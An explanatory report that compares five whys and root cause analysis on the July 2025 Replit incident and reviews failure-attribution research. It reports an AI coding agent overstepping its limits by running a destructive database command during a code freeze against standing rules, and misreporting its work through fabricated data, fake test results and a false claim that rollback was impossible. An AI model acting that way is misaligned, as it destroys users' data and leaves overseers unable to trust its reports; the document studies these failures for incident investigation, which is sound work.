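# CAST, five whys, the Swiss cheese model and root cause analysis compared on AI agent incidents

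## AI agent incidents and the Replit database deletion of July 2025

An AI agent is a language model joined to software that lets it act, for example by running commands, editing files or querying a database. An agent incident is an event in which the use of an agent led, directly or indirectly, to harm or loss. For example, an agent may delete records that a business depends on, or overwrite files that have no backup. An investigation then has to establish why the incident happened and what to change. Aviation, medicine and manufacturing have done this work for decades, and people investigating agent incidents can use their methods.

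In five whys, an investigator asks "why?" of each answer, about five times. Root cause analysis is a family of methods for tracing an event back to causes whose removal should prevent a repeat. Psychologist James Reason's Swiss cheese model represents an accident as a hazard passing through gaps in several layers of defence. An investigator using CAST (Causal Analysis based on System Theory), developed by the engineer Nancy Leveson, looks for failures of control across a whole system. The four methods can lead to different findings about the same event. A good example is the July 2025 incident in which an agent on the coding platform Replit deleted a customer's live database.

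### How an agent comes to act

A language model on its own only produces text. The software around it, called the scaffold, gives it tools and carries out its actions. At each step, the scaffold builds a prompt from the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's messages, a description of the available tools and the results of earlier steps. The model returns text, which may include a request to run a command. The scaffold runs the command with whatever passwords and access rights it holds, adds the output to the next prompt and calls the model again. This loop can repeat many times before a person looks at anything.

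A harmful act therefore depends on much more than the model. A different model, or the same model on a second run, might not have produced the command. The prompt also matters. Prompts have a limited length and scaffolds often shorten old conversation, so an instruction given on Monday may be missing from the prompt by Thursday. Some scaffolds hold certain commands until a person approves them. Permissions can matter most, since a deletion command fails if the agent has no password for the database. People settled all of this beforehand, when they chose the tools, granted access and decided where to keep the live data.

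### Losses, hazards and theories of accidents

A loss is harm, such as missing records or wasted work. A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to a loss under bad conditions. An agent with write access to a company's live records, on a project still under construction, is a hazard even when nothing goes wrong. In aviation, "incident" usually means an event that did not become an accident, but writers on AI also use the word for events that involve a loss.

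An accident model is a general theory of how accidents happen, and every method of analysis relies on one, even if its users don't realise it. Someone who sees accidents as chains of events will reconstruct the sequence and look for a step where it could have been interrupted. Someone who sees them as several defences failing together will list the defences. Someone who sees them as failures of control will ask who was supposed to keep the system within safe limits, and what they believed about it at the time. These investigators will collect different evidence about the same accident, so the choice of method partly determines what they conclude.

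A form can have an accident model built into it. The AI Incident Database's entry on the Replit deletion, *Incident 1152*, includes a machine-generated classification with a field for the entity, if any, that is the main cause, and the value given is "AI". The classification has no field for the database settings or for what the customer understood about them.

The stopping point is the finding at which an investigator stops asking for further causes. There is no natural stopping point, because each cause has earlier causes. The agent could run the command because it had permission, it had permission because of a default setting, and the setting followed from a decision about what kind of product to sell, which had causes of its own. In practice, investigators stop when they find something they can fix or someone they can blame, or when they run out of time or evidence.

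### The Replit incident

Replit runs a browser-based service on which users describe software in ordinary language and an agent writes and runs it, a practice known as vibe coding. Jason Lemkin is an investor and the founder of SaaStr, a community for people who build subscription software businesses. Gil reports in *Replit’s AI Agent Wipes Company’s Codebase During Vibecoding Session* that Lemkin set out to build a working app on Replit within 30 days and post about it as he went. Lemkin later explained in SaaStr's *The LIVE Complete Guide to Vibe Coding Without a Developer* that the app was to match company founders with executives.

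Replit used one database for preview, testing and production (the live version of an app), as heise's *Artificial intelligence* reported, so any change the agent made to the data while building the app also affected the live records. SaaStr concedes in its account of the incident that it had never imagined this. A Replit spokesperson told The Cyber Express' *Replit AI Agent Deletes Codebase and Lies About It* (2025) that developers could already set up separate databases, but had to do so by hand.

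The other feature is that Lemkin restricted the agent only by giving it instructions. In replit.md, a file of directives for the agent, he prohibited changes without explicit permission. He also declared code freezes, periods in which nobody is to change the code, by telling the agent. The platform did not enforce the permission rule or the freezes.

The dates below follow Lemkin's own posts where these are available.

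- 11 July: Lemkin begins posting about the trial. A day later he writes happily of a prototype that took him a few hours, in a blog post quoted by The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database, faked data* (2025).
- About 14 July, day four: the agent overwrites parts of the app unasked. By Gil's account it also produces false reports, invents people and writes fake entries into the database.
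- 16 or 17 July, day seven: Lemkin calls Replit the most addictive app he has ever used. Three and a half days into this project he has run up $607.70 in charges on top of his $25 monthly plan.
- 17 July, day eight: Lemkin and the agent rewrite the app's core pages. During a freeze, the agent runs the command `npm run db:push` and the live records disappear.
- 18 July, day nine: Lemkin publishes screenshots of the agent's admissions. The agent's output also states that a rollback, meaning a return to an earlier saved state, is impossible. He tries one, and it works. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, gets in touch with him that morning.
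- 20 July: Lemkin, who has gone back to work on the app, tries to impose another freeze, and the agent breaks it within seconds. Masad issues a public statement the same day.
- 22 July: Lemkin says that he will go on using Replit.

`npm run` starts a script that the project defines. A script called `db:push` usually changes a database's structure to match the one described in the code, which can delete tables that no longer fit, along with their contents. It is an ordinary development tool, and running it on a test database would probably have done Lemkin little harm.

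The agent reported the loss of records for 1,206 executives and "1,196+" companies, and SaaStr repeats these figures in its own account. Other parts of the agent's output deserve less trust. Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* (2025) quotes screenshots in which the agent describes destroying "months of work", though the trial was in its second week, and rates the catastrophe 95 out of 100 when Lemkin asks for a score. Lemkin was calmer and, according to heise, explained that the data were real but the app was a demo, and that he had lost around 100 hours of work.

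### What the two parties agree on

LatestLY's *Replit AI Goes Rogue* (2025) reproduces part of Masad's statement alongside Lemkin's posts. Masad confirmed that an agent working in development deleted data from the production database, and wrote that this "should never be possible". He added that Replit had backups, that a user could restore a whole project with one click, and that the agent had lacked access to the proper internal documentation. He also announced product changes, chiefly the automatic separation of the development and production databases. Lemkin's claim that the data was deleted is about as well supported as anything in the case, because Replit had every reason to dispute it if it could.

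The details about the wording of the freeze, the number of warnings and the concealment come from Lemkin's own account and screenshots. He accused the agent of hiding the deletion and of claiming that unit tests (small automatic checks of the code) had passed. In a post quoted in *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It* (Athrappully, 2025), he wrote that he found out only when a batch job failed and he pressed for a reason. In his statement, Masad acknowledged users' complaints about code freezes in general but did not address what Lemkin had typed.

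The agent most likely deleted the records late on Thursday 17 July 2025, and the deletion became public on Friday. Athrappully and the AI Incident Database both date it to 18 July, but in his post of that day, headed day nine, Lemkin wrote that it had happened "yesterday", which agrees with Gil's "day 8". The Register's dates are also a day later than the timestamp on at least one of Lemkin's posts, perhaps because of time zones.

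The claim that rollback was impossible was false, and Lemkin could have checked it. Replit (2025) had announced a "time travel" feature for project history on 16 May, in a notice that does not mention databases. Five days later, Neon, the company that supplied Replit's databases, described how the feature handled them. *Replit App History* (Soto, 2025) states that each saved checkpoint held the state of the data as well as the code, and that Neon typically kept this history for up to seven days. Replit's quick-start guide also covered database changes, as The Stack pointed out. The seven-day limit makes the false claim more serious, because rollback might have become impossible if Lemkin had believed the claim for a week.

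Sources differ on who recovered the data. Fortune (2025) reports that Lemkin recovered it manually. Fast Company credited Replit in the opening of an interview with Masad, which Universidad de Alicante's *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* quotes. Both accounts could be true if Lemkin used Replit's restore function, as his post saying that "the rollback did work" suggests. Nobody has published a count of the records before and after, so it is unclear whether all the data was recovered.

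### The 4,000 fictitious records

Many reports add that the agent made up about 4,000 people. Cybernews' *AI coding tool wipes production database, fabricates 4,000 users* (2025) puts the deletion, the invented users and lies told "to cover its tracks" in one headline. A reader could easily conclude that the agent filled the empty database with invented people to hide the loss. The Register, citing a video that Lemkin posted on LinkedIn, lists the 4,000 records among "other errors" and does not say when the agent created them.

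The better evidence suggests that the fabrication started earlier. Gil dates invented people and fake entries to day four, well before the deletion. In The Register's account, Lemkin also complained before the deletion that the agent was covering up bugs with fake data and fake reports. His complaint gives a different reason for the fabrications, which is that they made a faulty app look as if it worked. Neither SaaStr's account of the incident nor Masad's statement mentions the 4,000 records.

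Sources also differ on what Lemkin was referring to when he said he told the agent eleven times in capital letters "not to do this." The Register places the remark directly after the fictional people, Cybernews attaches it to unrequested code changes, and SaaStr ties it to the freeze. The agent seems to have fabricated data during the trial, starting before the deletion, but it is not established when it made these particular 4,000 records or what prompted it. An investigator would do better to treat the fabrication as a separate failure than as a cover-up of the deletion.

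### What the public record lacks

Masad promised a post-mortem "to determine exactly what happened". Replit then published material on its new safeguards, including Replit's *Doubling down on our commitment to secure vibe coding*, but no detailed post-mortem is public. Several other things are missing:

- The full conversation. Lemkin posted screenshots, and The Stack noted that he gave neither his exact prompts nor the entire sequence of events. His thread has him rewriting core pages on the day of the deletion, so the freeze presumably did not cover the whole day, but when it began is unknown.
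- The logs of the commands that the scaffold ran, with times and outputs. According to the agent's output, it ran the command after the database had appeared empty. If so, either something had already gone wrong with the data or the agent was looking in the wrong place, and the logs might show which.
- The script behind `npm run db:push` in this project, and any warning it displayed.
- The system prompt, the list of tools and the prompt as it stood at the moment of the command. Without these nobody outside can tell whether the freeze and the rules in replit.md were still in front of the model.
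- A firm statement of which model was running. Lemkin had used both Claude Opus 4 and the cheaper Claude Sonnet 4, made by Anthropic, and heise reports that he had apparently switched to Sonnet by then.

The agent's explanations of its conduct cannot fill these gaps, because a model generates such text after the event, in answer to a user's questions. Lemkin and Replit each had an interest in how the incident was described, because Lemkin had relied on a default he did not understand and Replit had a product to defend. Lemkin was candid about his part, saying on an episode that 20VC (2025) released on 24 July that he had learned early on to keep preview, staging (a rehearsal copy of the live system) and production apart. According to SaaStr's summary of the conversation, he also said that apps of this kind share one database "for speed".

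Any causal analysis of the incident is therefore a reconstruction from screenshots, posts and press statements. The methods can still be compared on how far back each one traces the causes, whether to the command, the shared database, or the decisions inside Replit that made a shared database the default. They can also be compared on what recommendations they produce and for whom, since Lemkin, Replit and Anthropic could each have changed something. A third comparison is how many hours and how much access to people each method requires, and whether that effort is justified for a loss that a rollback seems largely to have undone.

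## Five whys: follow one chain of causes to something fixable

Five whys comes from Toyota. The Institute for Healthcare Improvement credits it to Taiichi Ohno, the engineer behind the carmaker's system for organising factory work, while Atlassian's *In defense of 5 whys* traces it to Sakichi Toyoda in the 1930s. Ohno's best-known example, which the Lean Enterprise Institute's *5 Whys* quotes, is a machine that stopped. An overload had blown a fuse because a bearing lacked lubricant. The pump was not drawing enough lubricant because its shaft was worn, and the shaft was worn because the pump had no strainer and metal scrap had got in. Someone who asked "why?" only once would have replaced the fuse, and the new one would soon have blown too.

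The number of questions can vary. Ohno's staff sometimes needed three and sometimes eight, according to the Lean Enterprise Institute. Mark Graban, a consultant on Toyota's methods, points out in Lean Blog's *Even Ohno’s Classic “5 Whys” Example Deserves Another Why* (2026) that the machine example takes seven, because the first and last answers each contain two causes. For example, "There was an overload and the fuse blew" is given as one answer, but the overload is what made the fuse blow. Graban also thinks Ohno stopped too soon, because the answers don't explain why the strainer was missing. A mechanic may have removed it or the designers may have left it out, and each case would need a different remedy.

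NHS England and NHS Improvement's *Using five whys to review a simple problem* (2022) tells a team to write down the problem and why it happens, then ask "why?" again until everyone agrees on a key reason. In its example, a patient reaches the operating theatre late because of a long wait for a trolley. Staff had to find a replacement because the safety rail on the first trolley had broken. The rail broke because nobody regularly checked it for wear, so the remedy is a maintenance schedule.

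Toyota expected people to answer each why by going and looking. *Teruyuki Minoura (Toyota Exec) Talks About Problems with 5-Whys* (Paradies, 2007) reproduces a Toyota article in which Minoura, who had worked under Ohno, insists on observation over deduction. In an agent incident, observation would mean reading the command logs and the prompt, which nobody outside Replit can do for the July deletion.

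### Use in software companies

Software companies use five whys in post-mortems, the reviews that follow a failure. Entrepreneur Eric Ries describes the practice in *How to conduct a Five Whys root cause analysis* (Startup Lessons Learned, 2009). The company holds a meeting straight after an event such as a site outage, and invites the person who discovered the problem and someone from every department it affected. For each answer, the group asks why it happened and why the company's process did not prevent it. The person running the meeting then picks one fix for each level of the chain and assigns it to somebody, and the effort should be proportional to the harm.

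Nivi (2008) gives Ries's example of a site outage traced back to a new employee who had not learned to write tests for his code. The company makes five corrections, from restoring the site to changing how it onboards new engineers. Theo Klein, a reliability engineer at Google, says in *The One with STPA, Jeffrey Snover, and Theo Klein* that engineers have traditionally analysed outages by asking why five times and taking the fifth answer as the root cause.

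People who use five whys mostly defend it on practical grounds. Participants need no training, and five questions about a small incident should take less than an hour. The people answering already know the system, whereas an outside investigator would first have to learn it from them. The meeting also ends with a fix that somebody has to carry out.

A company can hold many of these meetings because each one takes little effort. The main facilitator at HubSpot, a marketing software company, took part in more than fifty over two years. After a run of bugs upset customers, the facilitator and two colleagues used the old analyses to assess the obvious response, which was to release software more slowly and have people check every release. They told the company's leaders that 80–90% of the worst problems would have happened anyway. HubSpot soon set up a team to improve its developers' tools. The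 percentage is HubSpot's own judgement, but a company that investigated only its largest failures would not have had these records to consult.

Ries accepts that any single analysis may be wrong. On Startup Lessons Learned, he calls five whys "a very forgiving practice", because a serious problem will keep coming back and the team will get another chance at it. That is reasonable for a slow page or a short outage, but much less so for an agent that can delete a customer's data.

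### Two chains from the Replit incident

The Replit incident supports at least two chains of five whys. Both start from the loss of the live records and have the same first answer.

The first chain is about the instruction:

1. Why did the live records disappear? The agent ran `npm run db:push`, and the database it changed held the live records.
2. Why did the agent run the command? The database had appeared empty, and the agent treated the push as safe.
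3. Why did nobody correct this before the command ran? The agent did not show Lemkin the change first.
4. Why did it not show him? It went ahead despite standing rules to show every proposed change and to wait for permission.
5. Why did the rules not stop it? The model ignored an instruction, as it had ignored others during the trial.

The second chain is about access:

1. Why did the live records disappear? The agent ran `npm run db:push`, and the database it changed held the live records.
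2. Why did that database hold the live records? The app had one database for preview, testing and production.
3. Why did it have only one? Lemkin had not set up a second.
4. Why had he not? He had no idea that the live app shared a database with the version under construction.
5. Why could they share one without his knowing? Replit's default setup let an agent in development reach production data.

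The first chain might lead Lemkin to write stricter instructions or switch to another model, and Anthropic to train its models to follow instructions better. The second would lead Replit to separate the databases.

The chains divide at the second answer because the first answer, as in Ohno's example, contains two facts, and each chain's second question is about a different one. A team that had written only "the agent ran a destructive command" would probably have continued to the model's disobedience, while one that had written "development work changed the live database" would probably have continued to Replit's default. The result therefore depends heavily on how somebody words the first answer, before the team has done much analysis.

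Five whys has no rule for choosing between the two chains. Tracey Richardson, a former Toyota group leader cited by Lean Blog, suggests stopping when the team can find a remedy that deals with the root cause and every symptom above it. Both chains pass that test. The command would not have run without Lemkin's approval if the model had obeyed the rules, and it would not have touched the live records if the databases had been separate. Jeff Liker, who writes about Toyota, looks for a "controllable cause that will make an impact". But Lemkin controlled the instructions and Replit controlled the default, so the result of Liker's test depends on who applies it.

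The access chain has better evidence because Replit confirmed the main facts. The second answer in the instruction chain relies on the agent's own explanation, which Analytics India Magazine reports from Lemkin's screenshots. The fifth answer holds only if the rules were still in the prompt when the model produced the command. If the scaffold had dropped them to save space, the model did not ignore them. A careful team might notice this, but it could also complete all five steps without checking.

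### Card's objection: one path among many

In *The problem with ‘5 whys’* (2016), Alan Card argues that hospitals should stop using the technique to investigate harm to patients. His main example is a drug given to the wrong patient. One team asks why nobody checked the patient's wristband and ends at a badly designed label printer. A second team skips a step or two and ends at the hospital's habit of treating printers as irrelevant to safety. A third asks why two patients with similar names were in the same room, finds that a norovirus outbreak had left the ward short of nurses, and traces the outbreak to poor infection control and a culture of "just get the job done".

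All three chains plausibly explain the same event. Card compares them with a diagram of the whole case, which has 30 causal pathways and more than 75 causes and contributing factors. One or two root causes would be less than 3% of the places where the hospital could act. That percentage exaggerates the loss, since some causes matter far more than others, but a team that has drawn only one chain cannot tell whether it has found an important cause.

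Card also objects to treating the last answer as the best place to act. If staff could not give a drug without scanning the patient's wristband, neither the printer nor the culture could cause this error again. Similarly, in the Replit incident, a scaffold that refused to run database commands until Lemkin approved them would have broken the instruction chain at its third answer, and the model's obedience would have mattered much less. A team that acted only on the fifth answer would miss this fix. The objection applies less to Ries's version, because his teams fix something at every level.

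Card claims that two teams would be unlikely to reach the same result, but he adapted his example from a published case and did not test the claim by giving several teams the same incident. The Replit chains suggest that his prediction is a good one. Card also criticizes the evidence for five whys, saying that the method's popularity did not come from any demonstration that it works.

The English health service has also become less enthusiastic about five whys. Its 2018 guidance, quoted in Patient Safety Learning's *Root cause analysis*, described the tool as a way to help staff tackle "the true cause of the problem". By 2022, NHS England and NHS Improvement called it "a very superficial review of a simple problem" and unsuitable as a key technique for investigating incidents in complex systems.

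### Allspaw's objection: the word "why"

John Allspaw, an engineer who writes about running large websites, objects to asking "why?" at all. On his blog, Kitchen Soap (2012), he complained that engineers want a single root cause because they are used to looking for the one bug to fix. He returned to the subject in Kitchen Soap (2014), an essay also available from O'Reilly as *The infinite hows*.

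In Allspaw's example, a server failed because an engineer used an obscure subsystem in the wrong way. The answer to the next "why?" is that the engineer did not know how to use it, and the answer after that is that the engineer's manager had not provided enough training. Each answer describes somebody's shortcomings, so asking "why?" has become asking "who?". The phrase "in the wrong way" also depends on hindsight, because the engineer presumably thought it was the right way at the time. Because each question follows up only one answer, the team misses what else people could have said about the tests they ran, the trade-offs they made or the time pressure they were under.

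Allspaw would ask "how?" instead. The interviewer asks each person for their story without first showing them any data, repeats it back to check it, and picks out the critical moments. For each one, the interviewer asks what the person noticed, what they expected to happen and what they were trying to achieve. Allspaw thinks this draws out much more detail. He also thinks investigators construct causes by deciding where to start and stop asking.

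The Replit case partly supports him. If somebody had asked Lemkin how he thought the app stored its data, his answer would probably have exposed the misunderstanding about the shared database, even if the team had been focused on the instruction chain.

Lemkin asked the agent why things had happened, and Tom's Hardware quotes its reply that it "panicked instead of thinking". Allspaw warns about this kind of answer, which names a state of mind but doesn't describe the conditions. But the agent's answer to "what were you seeing?" would have been no more reliable, and an investigator would still need the prompt and the tool outputs from each step.

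People can also ask "why?" in a way that avoids most of Allspaw's complaint. HPOG's *Human Factors Investigation Toolkit*, written for the oil and gas industry, includes five whys but tells investigators to ask why an action made sense to the person at the time, and not to accept "human error" or "complacency" as a cause. One of its model findings is that an operator opened the wrong valve because it was next to the right one and the same colour. This finding answers a "why?" question by pointing to the design of the valves.

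### Whether branches and a good facilitator help

Defenders of five whys say the critics attack a crude version of it. Atlassian argues that a chain can branch into a tree with several causes, that a person is never an acceptable root cause, and that everyone involved should take part. Graban (2009), in *The 5 Whys Only Work When They’re Sequential, Not Scattershot*, also expects a proper analysis to look more like a tree than a "vertical stick".

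The facilitator at HubSpot found that the chain of causes branched in almost every analysis. At each branch, the facilitator asks which improvement would prevent the broadest class of future problems, and does not let people argue about which cause is the real one. The facilitator also opens each meeting by saying that the group is preparing for a future in which "we're all just as stupid as we are today", which rules out promises to be more careful.

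Branching would have helped with Replit, because a team that wrote both second questions under the first answer would have recorded both chains. But someone has to think of both questions. If Lemkin had met with his own colleagues on the morning of 18 July, they would probably have produced only the instruction chain, because they did not know about the shared database. Replit's engineers did know, but Atlassian's advice to invite everyone involved is hard to follow when the customer, the platform and the model's developer are separate businesses.

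A facilitator using HubSpot's rules would probably have favoured the access chain. Asking the model to follow instructions next time is much like a developer's promise to be more careful, and when Lemkin tried another freeze on 20 July, the agent broke it within seconds. It is harder to say which fix would prevent the broadest class of problems. A perfectly obedient model would also have made no unrequested code changes, and separate databases don't prevent those. But separate databases protect live records from development mistakes by any model or person, and Replit could introduce them quickly, while nobody knew how to make a model obey every time. This is a sensible way to choose, but it relies on what the facilitator knows about software and language models, so another facilitator could follow the same steps and choose differently.

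The defenders also disagree about branching. On Startup Lessons Learned, Ries recognises that complex problems rarely have one cause, but he advises teams to stay on "just one line of inquiry" because he worries that reluctant participants will derail the meeting with side issues. His advice keeps meetings short, but at Replit it would have left out one of the two chains. The technique is also harder than it looks. A reader at a large drug company commented under Ries's post that they had yet to see a good five whys, including their own, because people skip steps and offer solutions as answers.

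Even a complete tree for the deletion would omit the agent's false claim that rollback was impossible, because the agent made the claim after the deletion and so it could not have been a cause. A team would have to start again from a different problem, such as why Lemkin believed for a time that he could not recover the data. Masad acknowledged that the agent lacked access to Replit's internal documentation, which would be a possible first answer.

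## Root cause analysis: find every cause whose removal would prevent a repeat

A team doing a full root cause analysis (RCA) would draw both the instruction chain and the access chain, look for others and check every link. Five whys is the simplest RCA method. In fuller methods, investigators usually build a timeline from logs and interviews, work back from the loss along several branches, and test whether each candidate was actually a cause. They then match a corrective action to each cause they decide to act on.

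Peter Ladkin (2012), in *Root Cause Analysis*, tried to tighten the method's loose vocabulary for an international standard. He defines a root cause as a necessary causal factor with no earlier cause "under the application of the stopping rule", which has to be reasoned and explicit. The root cause therefore still depends partly on where investigators choose to stop, as it does in five whys, but they have to write the rule down, so others can dispute it. Ladkin also objects to an official engineering definition in which analysts look for a cause "so it can be removed". If a car took a bend too fast, nobody can remove that cause, because it has already happened. People can only remove conditions that would contribute to the next accident, such as a default setting that is still in place.

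### The counterfactual test

Investigators test a candidate cause by asking whether the loss would have happened without it. Many do this informally, but in Why-Because Analysis, which Ladkin helped to develop, they apply the test to every link. Given two facts A and B, the analyst imagines a world as similar as possible to the real one, except that A did not happen. If B would not have happened either, A is a necessary causal factor of B, and the analyst draws an arrow from A to B. The resulting graph for an airline accident typically has 30 to 120 facts. This test comes from the philosopher David Lewis, who took the idea from David Hume.

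Six candidate causes of the Replit deletion give mixed results:

| Candidate cause | Without it, would the live records have disappeared? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The agent ran `npm run db:push` | Probably not, though by the agent's account the database already appeared empty | Passes, if this command did the damage |
| Development and production shared one database | No, because the command would have changed a test copy | Passes |
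| The scaffold did not hold database commands for approval | Probably not, because Lemkin wanted no changes during the freeze | Passes, if he would have refused |
| The model disregarded the freeze | No | Passes, if the freeze was still in the prompt |
| The agent could not consult Replit's internal documentation | Probably yes, though it might not have made the false claim about rollback | Probably fails |
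| The agent had earlier invented people and fake entries | Yes | Fails |

The shared database passes the test most clearly, because Replit confirmed the facts. The results for the other causes that pass depend on logs that only Replit has, or on a guess about what Lemkin would have done. Identifying the two causes that fail is also useful, because a team then knows what to leave out of its explanation of the deletion.

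Why-Because Analysis also tests whether the list of causes is complete, by asking whether the listed causes together were enough to produce the event. Suppose a team lists only the command and the shared database. These are not enough, because a `db:push` that only added a column would have left the records alone. The team also needs to know what the script changed and whether it displayed a warning first. Five whys has no step that would reveal this gap.

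Neither test ranks the causes. The command and the shared database were both necessary, so it makes no sense to call one of them 60% responsible. The counterfactual test also counts trivial causes. Ladkin imagines seeing smoke near his house, cycling off in a hurry and getting a puncture from nails he would otherwise have noticed. He uses the story to mock a loose definition of cause under which the smoke caused the puncture, but the smoke also passes the counterfactual test. Lemkin's decision to try Replit passes too, because the records would have survived if he had never tried it. A team still has to judge which of the necessary causes are worth changing.

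### Organisational causes, and counting incidents

Some RCA methods help investigators look beyond the immediate events. One is the Accimap, a causal graph that arranges facts in layers, from the accident at the bottom to the organisations at the top. Ladkin reproduces one that the Australian Transport Safety Bureau drew for a 2005 plane crash near Lockhart River. Of its 25 factors, only four are actions by individuals. Nine are weaknesses in risk controls, and three are influences from the organisations involved.

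An Accimap of the Replit deletion would place Replit's decision to leave customers to set up separate databases by hand above the shared database. The decision passes the counterfactual test because Lemkin would have had two databases if Replit had created them automatically. The reasons for the decision would sit higher still, but Replit has not published them.

The main advantage of a full RCA over five whys is that it finds several causes that different people can act on, including decisions the company made long before the incident. It also leaves a document that outsiders can check. A regulator or an insurer can challenge any arrow in the graph and ask whether the company carried out the action attached to each cause.

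If many companies analyse incidents under the same headings, the incidents can also be counted. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) proposes that insurers use a common incident database, adopt a standard set of incident types, and encourage or require structured forensic reports before they settle major claims. It cites the Closed Claims Project, which pooled medical malpractice data and used them to develop best practices that helped reduce deaths sharply. A few hundred comparable reports might show how often shared databases lead to losses, which can't be learned from a single deletion.

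### What EU rules ask for

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of the most advanced general-purpose models, and a voluntary Code of Practice describes one way to meet them. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the Code's final text on incidents, requires signatories to send an initial report within two to 15 days of learning that their model was involved in a serious incident, depending on the kind of harm. This report covers the chain of events, but the root cause analysis isn't due until the final report, no later than 60 days after the incident is resolved.

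The Code calls for an analysis that describes the model's outputs that led to the incident and "the factors that contributed to their generation", including the inputs and any failure or circumvention of the developer's safeguards. It does not define "root cause", require more than one, or mention a counterfactual test. It is also narrower than RCA as usually understood, because it concerns why a model produced certain text. An explanation of the Replit deletion could satisfy it without discussing the shared database, which would appear, if at all, in the chain of events.

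That focus makes sense because model developers know the most about their models. The chapter's drafters name Claude Opus 4, one of the models Lemkin had used, as an example of what the rules cover, so Anthropic, not Replit, would have filed any report. But the deletion probably would not have counted as a serious incident, because the nearest category is serious harm to property and Lemkin's rollback worked.

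The Code is stricter about evidence. It warns that relevant information may be "lost, overwritten, or fragmented" by the time a developer hears of an incident, so signatories agree to track it beforehand and to keep their documentation for at least five years.

Separate rules apply to AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) opened a consultation on how providers of these systems should report to national authorities. According to the draft, the Commission's *Bozza di linee guida Commissione UE 23 settembre 2025* (2025), the Act does not require providers to report incidents that fall short of "serious". For many deletions by coding agents, regulators will therefore never receive a root cause analysis to check.

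### Sorting the causes of agent failures

Counting incidents by cause requires categories. *A Survey on AgentOps* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025), a review of work on running and maintaining agents, sorts root causes into model, orchestration and system. The Replit deletion fits all three. The model ignored the freeze, if the freeze was in its prompt. The orchestration, which is how the scaffold directs the agent's steps, let a database command run without approval. The system gave development work access to live data. If an incident database allows only one category per incident, whoever fills it in will probably choose "model", and the count will overstate how often models are the problem.

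*Taming Uncertainty via Automation*, a 2025 paper by Moshkovich and Zeltyn of IBM, divides the causes more finely, into problems with the language model (such as violated instructions and ambiguous prompts), misuse of tools, poor coordination, and external factors such as malicious input. The deletion would fit under violated instructions, but the shared database has no obvious place, because it was a valid configuration that worked as Replit had designed it. Moshkovich and Zeltyn also describe root cause analysis for agents as underdeveloped, with few tools that can connect an agent's decisions to the failures that follow.

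By late 2026 some companies were doing this more carefully. *CARE* (2026) describes a process for customer-service agents. Where feasible, engineers replay a failed conversation and change the model, the instructions and the tools separately. If the failure disappears only when they change the tools, retraining the model would teach it to work around a broken tool. When they cannot isolate a cause, they record "multi-cause or unknown". That label would fit much of the Replit case, because nobody outside the company can run the replay.

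### Finding the failing step automatically

An agent's log can run to hundreds of steps, so researchers have built systems that read the log of a failed run and identify the step that caused the failure, a task they call failure attribution. They usually define the cause by a counterfactual test that considers only the steps of the run. Let σ be the run, f(σ) its outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure), and g(σ, i) the same run with step i corrected. Step i is the cause if f(σ) = 0 and f(g(σ, i)) = 1.

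The first benchmark, Who&When, contains failed runs by teams of agents, with the responsible agent and step marked by hand. In the paper that introduced it, *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025), the best method named the right agent 53.5% of the time and the exact step only 14.2% of the time. By October 2026, *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) had reached 72.3% and 52.7%. Its system maps which steps used the results of earlier ones, then traces suspicious steps back to their sources and forward to their effects. In one run, an agent retrieved a correct film ranking at step 12, a second agent left out a film when comparing rankings at step 16, and the wrong total appeared at step 19, and the system correctly identified step 16 as the source of the error.

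On a newer benchmark, Who&When Pro, Deng and colleagues identified the responsible agent with 85.4% accuracy and the step with 80.3%. Their accuracy was much lower, at 41%, for the type of error, which an investigator needs to know to count incidents by type. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) leaves out the benchmark's single-agent runs because attribution on them is "nearly saturated".

The higher scores partly reflect how the benchmark was built. Its builders took successful runs, injected one error into each and kept the runs that then failed (*ReCast*, 2026). This gives more reliable labels than a person's judgement, but injected errors can leave traces. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) found that the agent's recorded reasoning stopped at the faulty step in 310 of the 311 runs in one group. A simple program that looked at the words of each step separately found every error in that group.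 On a different benchmark, a similar program found 65.7% of injected errors but only 20% of the errors agents made on their own.

Deng and colleagues did not train their system on the labels, and Xu and Gao found that untrained language models mostly ignored the point where the reasoning stopped. So the 80.3% may well reflect genuine skill at finding errors, but those errors were planted. A step's position can also reveal the answer. According to *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026), always guessing the last step is right for 88% of the failed runs in one set of airline tasks and 96% in a set of retail tasks.

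Real failures are harder to diagnose, partly because the worst-looking step often comes after the mistake. One wrong click can take an agent to an irrelevant page, and the log then fills with failed attempts to recover. Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues (2026) call this downstream contamination in *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* Their method found the exact step where the mistake occurred in 23% to 62% of runs, depending on the test set and the model used. People also disagree about which step was critical. In *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), annotators' agreement was 0.91 for runs averaging 29 steps but 0.67 for coding runs averaging 120, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Agreement could be lower still for a project like Lemkin's, which lasted for days.

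With Replit's full log, a good system would probably pick the step at which the agent ran `npm run db:push`. This would save an investigator hours of reading and show which prompt to examine. Such diagnoses can also help improve agents. When Deng and colleagues used their system's diagnoses to revise an agent's written instructions, the agent's accuracy on later tasks was 6 to 15 percentage points higher than with the standard revision method.

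Even a perfectly accurate label would leave out most of the table of candidate causes, because the system chooses among the steps in the log, and neither the shared database nor the missing approval rule was a step. Wang and colleagues similarly criticize the definition for covering only the run itself, when much depends on the prompts written beforehand.

When correcting any of several steps would have prevented the failure, calling one of them the root cause also involves a choice that the label doesn't show. *HPFA* (2026) by convention chooses the earliest step whose replacement could have rescued the run, and treats later repairable steps as its consequences. For Replit, that might be a harmless-looking step from the first day, when the agent could have set up a second database. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses preset rules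 to separate the step that introduced an error from those that passed it on. Both are stopping rules in Ladkin's sense, and an investigator needs to know which one produced the label.

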